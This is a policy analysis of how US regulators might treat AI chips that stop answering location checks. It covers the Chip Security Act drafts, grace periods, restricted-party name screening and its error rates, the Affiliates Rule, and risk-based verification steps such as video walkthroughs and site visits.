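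The argument for a presumption has four premises: the holder knows the most about the chip, explaining its silence takes little effort, chips rarely go silent for lawful reasons, and diversion does serious harm.

The owner can usually check on a chip more easily than BIS can. The owner in Johor can walk to the rack, while BIS would have to send an officer. But the registered holder may have sold the chip, or a thief may have taken it. A supporter of the presumption can reply that each holder need only account for its own part of the chain, by naming the buyer and producing the contract. The duty to explain then passes to the buyer. This works until the chain reaches a shell company that has closed, and a smuggler would want the chain to end there. The last seller that still wants to buy chips may then be the only party with anything to lose.

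Explaining is also quick in most cases, since a holder can send a repair ticket in minutes, but forging one takes only minutes too. BIS should therefore ask for something that only a holder who has the chip can easily do, such as switching on the server to answer a landmark or mailing one of the server's GPUs to a US consulate.

Suppose holders can meet such a demand for 95% of lawful silent chips, and smugglers can meet it for 20% of diverted ones. Failure is then 16 times as likely for a diverted chip as for a lawful one (80% versus 5%). For the server in Johor, failure to meet the demand would raise the probability of diversion from 17% to about 76%, while meeting it would lower the probability to about 4%. A presumption is therefore much easier to defend after an unmet demand than after silence alone.

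The third premise is false for the server in Johor, because about five out of six chips that have been silent for 30 days are lawful. Supporters of the presumption could answer that it would make lawful silence rarer, since owners would report repairs and moves in advance. If unexplained silence fell from 2% of lawful chips to 0.2%, the probability that a silent chip had been diverted would be about 67%. But smugglers would also put more effort into faking replies. If that cut the silent share of diverted chips from 80% to 40%, the probability would fall to about 50%.

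The harm from diversion can be grave, but mostly when a forbidden user gets thousands of chips. Eight GPUs add little to a large cluster. But smugglers may move a large cluster one server at a time, which is a good reason to add up a customer's silent chips before judging how serious they are. Graver potential harm justifies acting at a lower probability of diversion, but it doesn't make diversion more likely.

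### How sure BIS should be before it acts

Let p be the probability that the chip was diverted, A the cost of acting against an innocent holder, and H the harm from holding back when the chip was diverted. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of holding back is p × H. Acting is the better choice when

p > A / (A + H)

H includes only the harm that the action would have prevented. The costs below are invented.

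| Action | Cost if the holder is innocent (A) | Harm prevented if not (H) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | $1 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ask the holder | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Send an inspector | $15,000 | $100,000 | 13% |
| Refuse a license for the next order | $5 million | $10 million | 33% |
| Prosecute | 10 units | 1 unit | 91% |

The last row uses the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Juries have to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that has no official percentage.

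When a chip has been silent for one day, the probability that it was diverted is 6%, which justifies a repeat check and a question. Thirty days of silence justifies an inspection, unless the inspector has a better lead. If a demand to account for the chip goes unmet, the probability of diversion is 76%, which would justify refusing a license but not prosecuting anyone.

These actions also depend on different facts. An inspector wants to know whether this server is missing. A licensing officer has to judge whether the customer would divert the next order. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person willfully broke the law. If a thief stole the server from an honest company, the server was diverted, but the company is not guilty of anything.

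The formula also shows which actions a presumption based on 30 days of silence could justify. At a probability of 17%, acting makes sense only if the harm to an innocent holder is less than about a fifth of the harm it would prevent. A short pause in new shipments might meet that condition, but a large fine wouldn't.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Two versions of the Chip Security Act show how much the choice of trigger matters. Neither includes a presumption of diversion.

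Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It would require anyone with a license or other authorization to export a chip to tell BIS promptly after obtaining "credible information" that the chip is somewhere other than the location in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to.

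Silence alone is not credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, so an exporter could get no replies from the server in Johor for a year and have nothing to report. The clause does not require the exporter to ask about the silence either. But the clause is broader than the supporters' fact sheet suggests, because an exporter would have to report a credible sign of a wrong location before anyone had confirmed a diversion.

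In June 2026 Huizenga offered a different text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a chip's security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the department adds. Any such rule would have to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism.

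The table applies both texts to specific cases. It assumes that timing checks are the only mechanism in use and that the department adopts the reporting rule in full, although the amendment says only that the department "may" do so.

| Case | 2025 text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Server in Johor is silent and nobody knows why | No report | Report after the repair period |
| Chip in Hanoi keeps giving inconclusive results | No report | Report after the repair period |
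| Server licensed only for Johor answers from Osaka | Report | No report |
| Owner in Johor sells the server to an unauthorized local user without moving it | Report, if the exporter learns of it | No report |
| Owner disables the location software to avoid checks | Report, if the exporter learns of it | Report |
| Chip gives a quick signed reply to a landmark in Shanghai | Report | Report |

The amendment would therefore cover many more silent and inconclusive chips but exclude moves between permitted countries. Excluding those moves would remove one common kind of false alarm, but it would also miss some unauthorized users and the early stages of a smuggling route through a third country.

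The amendment would also give the department much more discretion. The 2025 text required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. The amendment allows a year, and the department could accept periodic audits or attestations from a reliable company instead of pings. Requirements could vary by region and company, depending on the risk of diversion. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text would require only what the department itself recommends to Congress.

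A company with a silent server would face questions and perhaps penalties, but the amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely.

### The bill's progress

AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the original House bill as H.R. 3447, proposed on May 15, 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

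The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Bullis, 2026). An amendment can be offered without becoming part of the bill, so the June wording is better evidence of what the sponsor wanted than of what the House adopted.

In the Senate, a package of changes to the defense bill was to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to a July news report reposted as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Meanwhile, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the Iran war. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,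 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with a Senate committee's version.

The chip measures' prospects improved on December 3, when Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed them for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's approval. Shortly before Scott's endorsement, an advocate of AI regulation gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026).

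The Chip Security Act was still not law on December 5, and negotiators were expected to release the final defense bill within days. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) listed inspections, company attestations and pings as options in the draft. Both descriptions fit the June amendment better than the 2025 text, but neither includes the wording of the reporting duty, where a change of a few words could add or remove thousands of reports.

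### How long is a reasonable time?

If Congress adopts the June wording, the Commerce Department will have to choose a grace period, the time a company has to fix a silent chip before reporting it. The earlier invented figures for silence give a sense of the trade-off. In a fleet of a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 5,000, the number of silent chips past the deadline at any one time would be:

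| Grace period | Lawful chips | Diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 59,700 | 4,000 |
| 7 days | 39,800 | 4,000 |
| 30 days | 19,900 | 4,000 |
| 90 days | 9,950 | 4,000 |

Extending the period from 7 to 30 days would spare half the lawful chips and give a smuggler 23 more days. Extending it further, to 90 days, would spare only another 9,950 and give the smuggler two more months, during which the chips could change hands again.

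Each step can have its own deadline. The seller could ask the owner for an explanation after a week, report to BIS after a month, and stop new shipments after three months without a good answer. This would follow the order of the thresholds above, with the least burdensome steps first.

BIS would do better to count the deadline from the last confirmed reply, or from the date a new chip was first due to report, and to allow extensions only with evidence such as a repair order. If the clock restarted with every new excuse, an owner could promise a repair every 29 days and never reach the deadline. Companies would need to know the deadline to comply with it, so BIS couldn't keep it secret the way California does its grace period for ankle monitors. It could still question randomly chosen owners before the deadline, so that smugglers couldn't count on the full period.

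### Warning signs in export law

Red flags are warning signs that oblige a seller to ask questions. They include a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business and a buyer who is reluctant to say how it will use the product. In May 2025, BIS published additional red flags for AI chips, such as a data center that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling to run them. A seller that can't resolve a red flag should refrain from the sale or take the matter to BIS.

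Regulators could treat unexplained silence from a customer's existing chips as a red flag when the customer places its next order. The seller would then have to ask what happened to the first batch before shipping the second. The "knowledge" that makes a seller liable includes awareness of a high probability of diversion, but the regulations don't define "high" with a number. A 17% chance is hard to call high, while a 76% chance after the customer has failed to meet a demand might qualify.

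This duty has two gaps when applied to silent chips. It applies mainly to new transactions, so a smuggler who never orders again may never have to answer. It also depends on what the seller can see. A chipmaker without tracking data doesn't know which chips have gone silent and has nothing to explain, so collecting the data exposes it to new legal risk. The ban on deliberate ignorance that Avellar and Grunewald describe doesn't close this gap, because it is hard to accuse a company of ignoring a tracking system it never built. A legal duty to track chips would remove the advantage of not collecting the data.

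### When a government blocks an inspection

The closest American precedent for a presumption is a policy that BIS adopted in October 2022. Some governments, most notably China's, had delayed or prevented visits to check how companies were using American products. Under the policy, if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would move to add the company to the Unverified List, which names foreign companies that BIS has been unable to vet. Exporters can't use license exceptions to ship to a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping goods that require no license.

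If the government still blocked the check after another 60 days, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List. Sellers need a license to ship controlled goods to companies on that list, and BIS's default is often to deny it.

BIS can impose restrictions because of a missing inspection, without finding that the company diverted anything. The restrictions tighten in stages and affect future sales instead of punishing past ones. The policy also seems to have changed behavior. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after Beijing allowed checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow had not.

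The main objection to this policy is that a company can lose its supplies because of a decision its government made. BIS answers that it can't rely on a buyer it is unable to check, whoever is at fault. That justifies restricting exports but not calling the buyer a smuggler. The case for restrictions is weaker when a chip is merely silent, because the cause may be a loose cable, whereas a blocked inspection involves a specific request and a refusal. A chip rule modeled on the policy would start its first 60 days when BIS asked the owner to produce the chip, not when the replies stopped.

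### Fishing vessels that lose their trackers

The European Union has a gentler rule for fishing vessels at least 12 meters long, which have to carry a satellite tracker. Under detailed rules from 2011, if the tracker failed at sea, the captain had to report the vessel's position by other means every four hours. If the authorities received no data for 12 hours, they had to notify the captain or operator. After more than three such gaps in a year, the authorities had to have the device checked and investigate whether anyone had tampered with it. A vessel that reached port with a broken tracker generally couldn't leave until the device worked.

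These rules did not presume illegal fishing, but they required captains to provide substitute evidence while the tracker was down and repair it before the next trip. Because a captain could report a false position, repeated failures led to an investigation. An overhaul of EU fisheries control that began to apply in January 2026 extends tracking to smaller boats, some of which have until 2030 to comply.

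A chip owner could similarly provide live video of a silent server until it was back online. The equivalent of being held in port would be a pause in new deliveries. The owner could keep using the chips it had but couldn't buy more until it had accounted for the silent ones. This would put the most pressure on growing cloud companies and hardly any on a front company that had already received all the chips it wanted.

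### Isolated sites, small firms and foreign buyers

For air-gapped sites, which can't answer pings, the June amendment would let the department accept audits and inventories instead. Owners should have to apply for this before delivery, because an owner who declares a site air-gapped only after its chips go silent may be inventing an excuse. The June text still calls these audits "periodic" instead of random, a wording Rehman criticizes in the bill because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. A smuggler who knows the date could also borrow chips to fill empty racks.

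Local privacy or data-storage laws may prevent some owners from sending location data abroad. The amendment directs the Commerce Department to propose flexible arrangements for countries with such laws. One option would be for a local auditor to check the chips and pass on only the result.

A presumption would burden small firms more than large ones. If each explanation takes three hours, a company with 5,000 chips at one site would spend three hours explaining a power cut, while 50 small firms in the same blackout would spend 150 hours between them. A firm with a single server also goes completely silent whenever that server fails, which would make it look like a front company. BIS could give small holders a longer grace period, but smugglers would then split their orders among many small firms. To prevent this, BIS could combine the chip counts of firms that share an owner, an address or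 a supplier before deciding which firms qualify.

The amendment is less favorable to foreign buyers. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States, and companies with American headquarters could vouch for their own chips abroad if they kept secure control of them. A foreign cloud company could do so only if the department judged it reliable. This makes some sense because American companies are easier to investigate and punish. But a careful Malaysian company could face stricter checks than a careless American competitor operating nearby.

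A buyer could also have trouble contesting a mistake. The amendment would apply the administrative procedures of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempt most BIS decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. A buyer that BIS wrongly presumed to be a smuggler might have to ask BIS itself to reconsider. Any presumption should therefore come with a written reason, a deadline for BIS to answer the buyer's evidence, and a review by an official who didn't make the original decision.

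## False matches when exporters screen customer names

Exporters already deal with false alarms before a chip ships. In restricted-party screening, a company checks the names and addresses of everyone involved in a sale, including the buyer, the end user, the freight company and any middlemen, against government lists of restricted parties. Someone then has to decide whether each near match is the listed party or an unrelated one with a similar name.

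### How a fuzzy search scores a name

The US government combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments into the *Consolidated Screening List*, which it updates every morning. The combined list includes the Entity List and the Unverified List, described earlier, and the Denied Persons List, which can rule out a sale altogether.

An exact search would miss a listed company whose name is spelled differently, so the tool also offers a fuzzy search, which scores each near match. The U.S. Department of Commerce calculates the score from the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. As the International Trade Administration explains, "star" is one change away from "stir", "stars" and "tar". The Treasury's search tool also compares how names sound, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021).

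A common way to turn the distance into a score is:

score = 100 × (1 − changes / length of the longer name)

Suppose the list contains the name Abd al-Rahman, which has 13 characters including the space and hyphen. The Turkish spelling, Abdurrahman, is four changes away and scores 69. Abd al-Rahim, a different name, is three changes away and scores 77. Any threshold low enough to catch the Turkish spelling would also catch Abd al-Rahim.

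### Why unrelated parties match

Some false matches involve different people with the same name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. A rule-based matching program gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1, but their ID numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people. Often there is little besides the name to compare, because the median record in the dataset has only five fields filled in.

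Transliteration causes both false matches and missed matches. Several Chinese companies whose names use different characters can all become "Huaxin" in Latin letters. One Chinese surname can also appear as Zhang, Chang or Cheung, and one Russian first name as Yuri, Yury or Iurii.

Long generic words make company names look more alike than they are. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, treat NPC International and NVC International as different companies, but the formula above gives them a score of 94. Expanding abbreviations helps with some names but creates errors in others, since "St." can mean street or saint. Addresses can also mislead, because many small companies register at the office of the same corporate-services firm. In 2024 BIS began adding some Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List without company names, so an honest company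 at one of them would also match.

### One more listed party, 600 more false matches

Suppose an exporter screens 20,000 customers, of whom 10 are on a list. These figures are invented:

| Match threshold | Listed parties found | False matches | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 7 | 60 | 10% |
| 90 | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 85 | 9 | 800 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 85 finds one more listed party and adds 600 false matches. Clearing those matches at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours.

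Now suppose the exporter keeps the threshold at 85 but also has company registration numbers, which rule out 95% of the false matches. That leaves 40 false matches, fewer than at a threshold of 95, and the exporter still finds nine listed parties rather than the seven it would find at 95.

### Measured error rates

People in the industry often say that more than 90% of screening alerts are false. Good public measurements for exporters are hard to find, but banks screen customers in much the same way.

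*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) compared a simple date-of-birth rule with three language models that a bank could run on its own computers to clear name matches. The test used 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the British and EU sanctions lists. The last column counts people whom the name search found but the next step wrongly cleared.

| Method | Innocent customers still flagged, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 |
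|---|---|---|
| Name search alone | 135.5 | 0 |
| Date-of-birth rule | 24.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek model | 16.9 | 21 |
| Qwen model | 7.0 | 24 |
| Gemma model | 0.6 | 17 |

The date rule removed 82% of the false matches without wrongly clearing anyone on the list. The models removed more because they could tell similar surnames apart, but they wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people. Huyut therefore suggests, but did not test, a system in which a rule compares the dates and a model compares only the names.

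These figures leave out 21 faulty test customers, whose dates of birth were supposed to differ only slightly from those on the list but conflicted with them. With these customers included, the models had passed a safety test that Huyut specified in advance. Huyut discovered the fault because the date rule, which should have missed nobody, missed some of them.

The name search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, more than any of the models did. It found only 69% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. The test deliberately included many listed people and namesakes, so a real bank would have different alert rates.

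Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve, compared large language models with fuzzy matching on company names and addresses. The models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones, but they took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, which the fuzzy methods did in seven milliseconds. Using the models only for pairs with middling fuzzy scores cut their time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. The names came from ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Australia, but not from China, Russia or any Arabic-speaking country, whose names are hardest to transliterate.

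The script in which names are written can greatly affect how well a model matches them. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a small Qwen model recognized 35.1% of matching pairs when both names were in Latin letters, but 8.5% when the same names were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi.

The largest test, by Smith and colleagues, used 755,540 pairs of records, most of which human analysts had judged. The rule-based program and GPT-4o each found 99% of the true matches, but the rule-based program also accepted about 62% of the non-matching pairs, compared with only about 4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's precision, the share of accepted pairs that were true matches, was also 99%, but 77% of all the pairs were true matches. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would give a precision of about 20% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for the rule-based program.

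Regulators have mainly tested whether firms miss listed parties. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2026), gave 17 banks and payment firms a set of exact names and a set with small changes, such as a missing letter. Most did well with exact names, but only seven did well with altered names when screening customers, and five when screening transactions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that systems identified the right party in 90% of alerts for exact names and 75% for variants, according to A-Team Insight. A firm could do well in such tests by setting a very low match threshold, but its staff would then have many more false matches to review. This is also risky, because Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) lists alert handling as a common cause of suspected breaches.

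### Clearing a match and keeping it cleared

When a customer appears to match an entry on the Consolidated Screening List, the government advises the exporter to investigate further before going ahead and to check the entry in the Federal Register, its official journal. In practice, an analyst compares addresses, registration numbers or dates of birth, and asks the customer for documents if those don't settle the question.

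The policy in Huyut's test required clear evidence that the customer was someone else before a match could be cleared. A missing detail is not such evidence, and the policy also treated a different nationality or a date with the day and month swapped as insufficient. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a further safeguard for merging records from different watchlists. One language model judges each pair, a second looks for reasons to distrust that judgment, and if the models disagree, a person decides.

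US export rules generally require companies to keep records of their transactions for five years. The record of a cleared match should identify the list entry, the details that conflicted, the documents that proved the conflict and the person who decided, so that others can check the decision later, which they can't do from a note containing only the words "false match".

Many companies also keep a list of customers they have already cleared, so that the same false match doesn't return every month. But a clearance can become outdated. The government may add a new alias to the list entry, or a listed company may buy the customer. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) found that 1,065 of 4,424 subsidiaries in a US supplier registry had more than one parent company in their recorded history. A clearance should therefore apply to one customer and one list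 entry, and expire when either changes.

### Companies that match nothing

A smuggler can avoid a match by using a new company. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes ALX Solutions, a California company that allegedly shipped AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. Its founders set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for those chips. In another case, the alleged smugglers ordered chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor.

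If 99% of honest customers and 99% of front companies produce no match, a clean search has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help an exporter tell them apart. Better clues in the ALX case included payments from Chinese companies that weren't the stated buyers, and customers without the equipment to use the chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend searching corporate filings for hidden links to listed companies, though they rate this as only moderately effective and note that exporters can't use it to monitor a customer after the sale.

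### The 50% ownership rule

Entity List restrictions traditionally did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too, so a listed company could keep buying through a new one. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2025) makes exporters liable even if they didn't know who owned the customer. An exporter that can't determine the ownership share must resolve the question, apply for a license or find an applicable exception. A significant minority stake held by a listed company is also a red flag.

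Under the Affiliates Rule, if two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a customer, the restrictions apply to that customer because the combined stake is 55%. Latham & Watkins' *US Commerce Department Adopts Affiliates Rule Expanding Export Restrictions* explains that the calculation applies separately at each level of ownership. If listed company A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, the restrictions cover C even though A's indirect share is only 25%.

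This greatly increases what an exporter has to search. WireScreen (2025), which sells ownership data, counted about 1,300 listed parties linked to China and more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule would add, including some that had closed. BIS acknowledged that its screening list would no longer name every restricted company.

Fuzzy matching can't fill that gap, because a subsidiary's name may have nothing in common with its owner's. Gupta's example is Blue Aerospace, which belongs to HEICO. Nearly a quarter of the ownership links in Gupta's dataset of US government suppliers connected companies whose names shared no distinctive word. The best of five name-matching methods found only 4.2% of those links, compared with 100% where the names were identical. Exporters would need ownership records, which are also imperfect. Two versions of the same US registry named substantially different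 parents for 18.5% of the companies Gupta compared.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. The rule was still suspended in early December 2026.

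AI chip exporters have to research ownership anyway. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement that took effect on November 19. It applies to chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, whatever the company's own name or location.

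### Better data for chip alerts

A chip's signed reply identifies it exactly, so a tracker can't confuse two chips the way a name search confuses two people. Where the chip is and who has it remain uncertain. As in name screening, better data can help more than changing a threshold, such as the length of a grace period. A repair record or a reading from a second landmark can settle a case that more waiting would not.

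The date-of-birth rule worked so well partly because none of the invented customers had a false date of birth. A smuggler would lie about a repair, so chip alerts need to be checked against records that the chip's holder didn't write.

BIS and chipmakers should also record why they closed each alert, in enough detail for someone else to check. A plausible explanation isn't enough. In 17 of its 24 errors, Huyut's Qwen model correctly described the name and date as compatible with the list entry but still cleared the customer. For a repaired chip, the record could include the repair order, both serial numbers and the replacement's first confirmed reply. That record should close only the one alert, because a repair in March doesn't explain why a chip stops replying in June.

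Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts would catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If one in 1,000 closed alerts involved a real diversion, BIS would have to recheck about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting test cases, as the Finnish regulator did with altered names, would take less work. For example, BIS could arrange for a cooperative data center to move a few servers without telling the chipmaker's analysts, and see whether they reported the move or explained it away.

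## Sorting alerts by risk

A tracker can fail to distinguish a server out for repair from one on its way to Shanghai, because both stop replying. An analyst who has time for only ten of 50 open alerts needs other information to choose which to investigate, such as who holds the chips, how they were shipped and whether the site could run them. A risk score combines these facts into one number.

### Two alerts that look the same

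The calculation extends the method used earlier for silent chips:

odds of diversion = prior odds × ratio for fact 1 × ratio for fact 2 × …

The prior odds depend on the type of customer and the country, and each further fact contributes a likelihood ratio.

Suppose two servers in Johor, each with eight GPUs, last replied 30 days ago. One belongs to a cloud company that has run data centers in Malaysia for ten years, and a repair ticket from an outside service firm lists the server's serial number. The other belongs to a year-old reseller, and nobody can identify a data center that it or its customers use. The numbers below are illustrative.

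| | Cloud company | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds for this type of customer in Malaysia | 1 to 999 | 1 to 99 |
| Silent for 30 days | × 40 | × 40 |
| Repair ticket from an outside firm | × 0.1 | – |
| New firm with no known data center | – | × 15 |
| Odds of diversion | 4 to 999 | 600 to 99 |
| Probability of diversion | 0.4% | 86% |

The ticket's ratio is 0.1, assuming that 60% of lawful servers silent for a month have such a ticket, compared with 6% of diverted ones. If the company had written the ticket itself, the ratio would be closer to 1. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) similarly warns that buyers who intend to divert a product will not admit it on end-use certificates, in which they describe their own plans. The table doesn't count the reseller's lack of a ticket against it because nobody has asked it for one yet.

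The reseller's age and its lack of a data center share one ratio because new firms often have no data center, even when they are honest. If half of diverting resellers are new, compared with 10% of lawful ones, the ratio for age is 5. If 80% of diverting resellers have no known data center, compared with 8% of lawful ones, the ratio for that fact is 10. Multiplying the two as if the facts were unrelated gives 50 and a 95% probability of diversion. But if both facts are true of 45% of diverting resellers and 3% of lawful ones, the correct combined ratio is 15.

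Few agencies will have enough data to measure such overlaps. A cautious alternative is to group related facts and count only the strongest in each group. For the reseller, that means using 10 instead of 15, which gives a probability of 80%. If the prior odds already describe new resellers, the firm's age can't count again. Eight silent GPUs in one server also count as a single fact.

### What the available records can show

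A company's age is easy to look up but weak evidence on its own, because the AI boom has created many honest new cloud companies. Ownership can reveal more but is harder to establish. Kondi studied the owners of Megaspeed, which reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and concluded only that they "may have ties" to China.

Payments can be stronger evidence, since an honest buyer rarely has an unrelated company pay for its servers. Morrison Foerster reports that one defendant who pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, a US smuggling case, had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. In the ALX case, which the firm also describes, the exporter allegedly named freight forwarders as the final users of the chips. A freight forwarder ships goods for other companies and has no obvious use for an AI server.

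An analyst can compare an order's size with the site's power supply. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 servers need about 5 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's contract with the utility is for 1 megawatt, at least 400 of the servers can't be running there at full load. They may be in storage while the buyer waits for a larger connection, so the analyst should ask to see them. An adequate power supply proves less than a shortfall does, because a smuggler can give the address of a real data center.

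Shipping records can show a route but miss smugglers who disguise their goods. Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million and averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. She counted only chips that the records named explicitly. The Gatekeeper defendants allegedly relabeled chips and declared them as "adapters", so a search for Nvidia products would not find them.

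Mismatches between two countries' trade records are evidence about a trade route, not about a particular server. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a persistent gap is direct evidence that one side is misreporting. Some difference is normal, because importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, and trade through Hong Kong can distort the figures. Totals can also hide changes over time. The cumulative gap between US and Chinese records was only 1.3% for 2018 through 2024, but the Council's article describes a structural break within that period.

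A surge in trade is weaker evidence of smuggling than a mismatch. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. Smuggling could cause such a surge, but so could Malaysia's data center construction. The category also covers far more than AI servers.

Repair and warranty records can help show whether chips are where they are registered. At the replacement rate measured on the Delta supercomputer, a company running 5,000 GPUs for two years would replace about 45. If it has never asked for a replacement, the chips may be somewhere else, though the company might also use an independent repair firm. A warranty claim from Hong Kong for a chip registered in Johor would be much stronger evidence, but a careful smuggler wouldn't file one.

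Comparing chips from the same shipment can reveal a problem that no single customer's record would show. Suppose a distributor splits 50 servers among five unrelated buyers, and 30 of the servers go silent within a month. If servers with the same firmware from other distributors are still replying, the most likely common factor is the distributor or the freight company. The analyst should open one case about the shipment and leave each buyer's score unchanged until there is evidence about that buyer.

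### From a repeat check to a site visit

The table lists the verification methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe in the order they would be applied to a single alert. The costs and delays are assumptions, except the lower figure for a site visit, which follows from an estimate for private auditors discussed below. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's untested judgments of how hard each method is to evade.

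| Step | Cost | Delay | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check from a second landmark | $1 | 1 day | High |
| Ask the operator | $500 | 3 days | – |
| Compare shipping, repair and inventory records | $500 | 1 week | Low |
| Live video walkthrough | $1,000 | 1 week | Medium |
| Return of a named chip | $2,000 | 1–2 weeks | High |
| Site visit | $3,000–$15,000 | 2–8 weeks | High |

In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, show serial numbers or hold up a code the auditor has just sent. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or AI-generated video. For a silent server, the best request is to switch it on so that it responds to a landmark during the call.

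For the chip returns described earlier, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records would show where the package was sent from. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. The US embassy or consulate that received the chip would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

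The two-day limit may still leave enough time to fly one GPU back from Shanghai. Asking for several chips at once makes that harder. If a holder has diverted half of its 64 silent chips, the chance that it still has all five chips in a random request is less than 3%.

On a site visit, inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet against the credentials the company sent in advance. They should also test whether the equipment works, which would expose dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case.

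Checking alerts in this order can save a lot of money. Suppose 100 alerts arrive and a repeat check resolves 40. Questions and records resolve another 40, walkthroughs resolve 12 and returns resolve five, which leaves three for site visits at $15,000 each. The total cost is about $141,000, compared with $1.5 million for visiting all 100 sites.

The disadvantage is that an alert that goes through every step could take more than two months, and the operator learns of the suspicion in the first week. The score should therefore determine the step at which an alert starts. The cloud company's server scores 0.4%, below the 1% that justified even a question in the earlier cost example, so the analyst can record the ticket and set a date by which the server should reply. The reseller's server scores 86%, which justifies skipping the phone call and making an unannounced visit.

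### Private auditors

BIS doesn't have enough officers to make many such visits. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of certain products hire private auditors accredited by BIS. BIS could make this a license condition, or exempt a sale from licensing if the buyer used an auditor. BIS would approve each auditor's inspection plan and could penalize an auditor that didn't carry it out. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and new specialist firms could compete for the work.

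The proposal estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. BIS would need six to 14 full-time staff to run the program.

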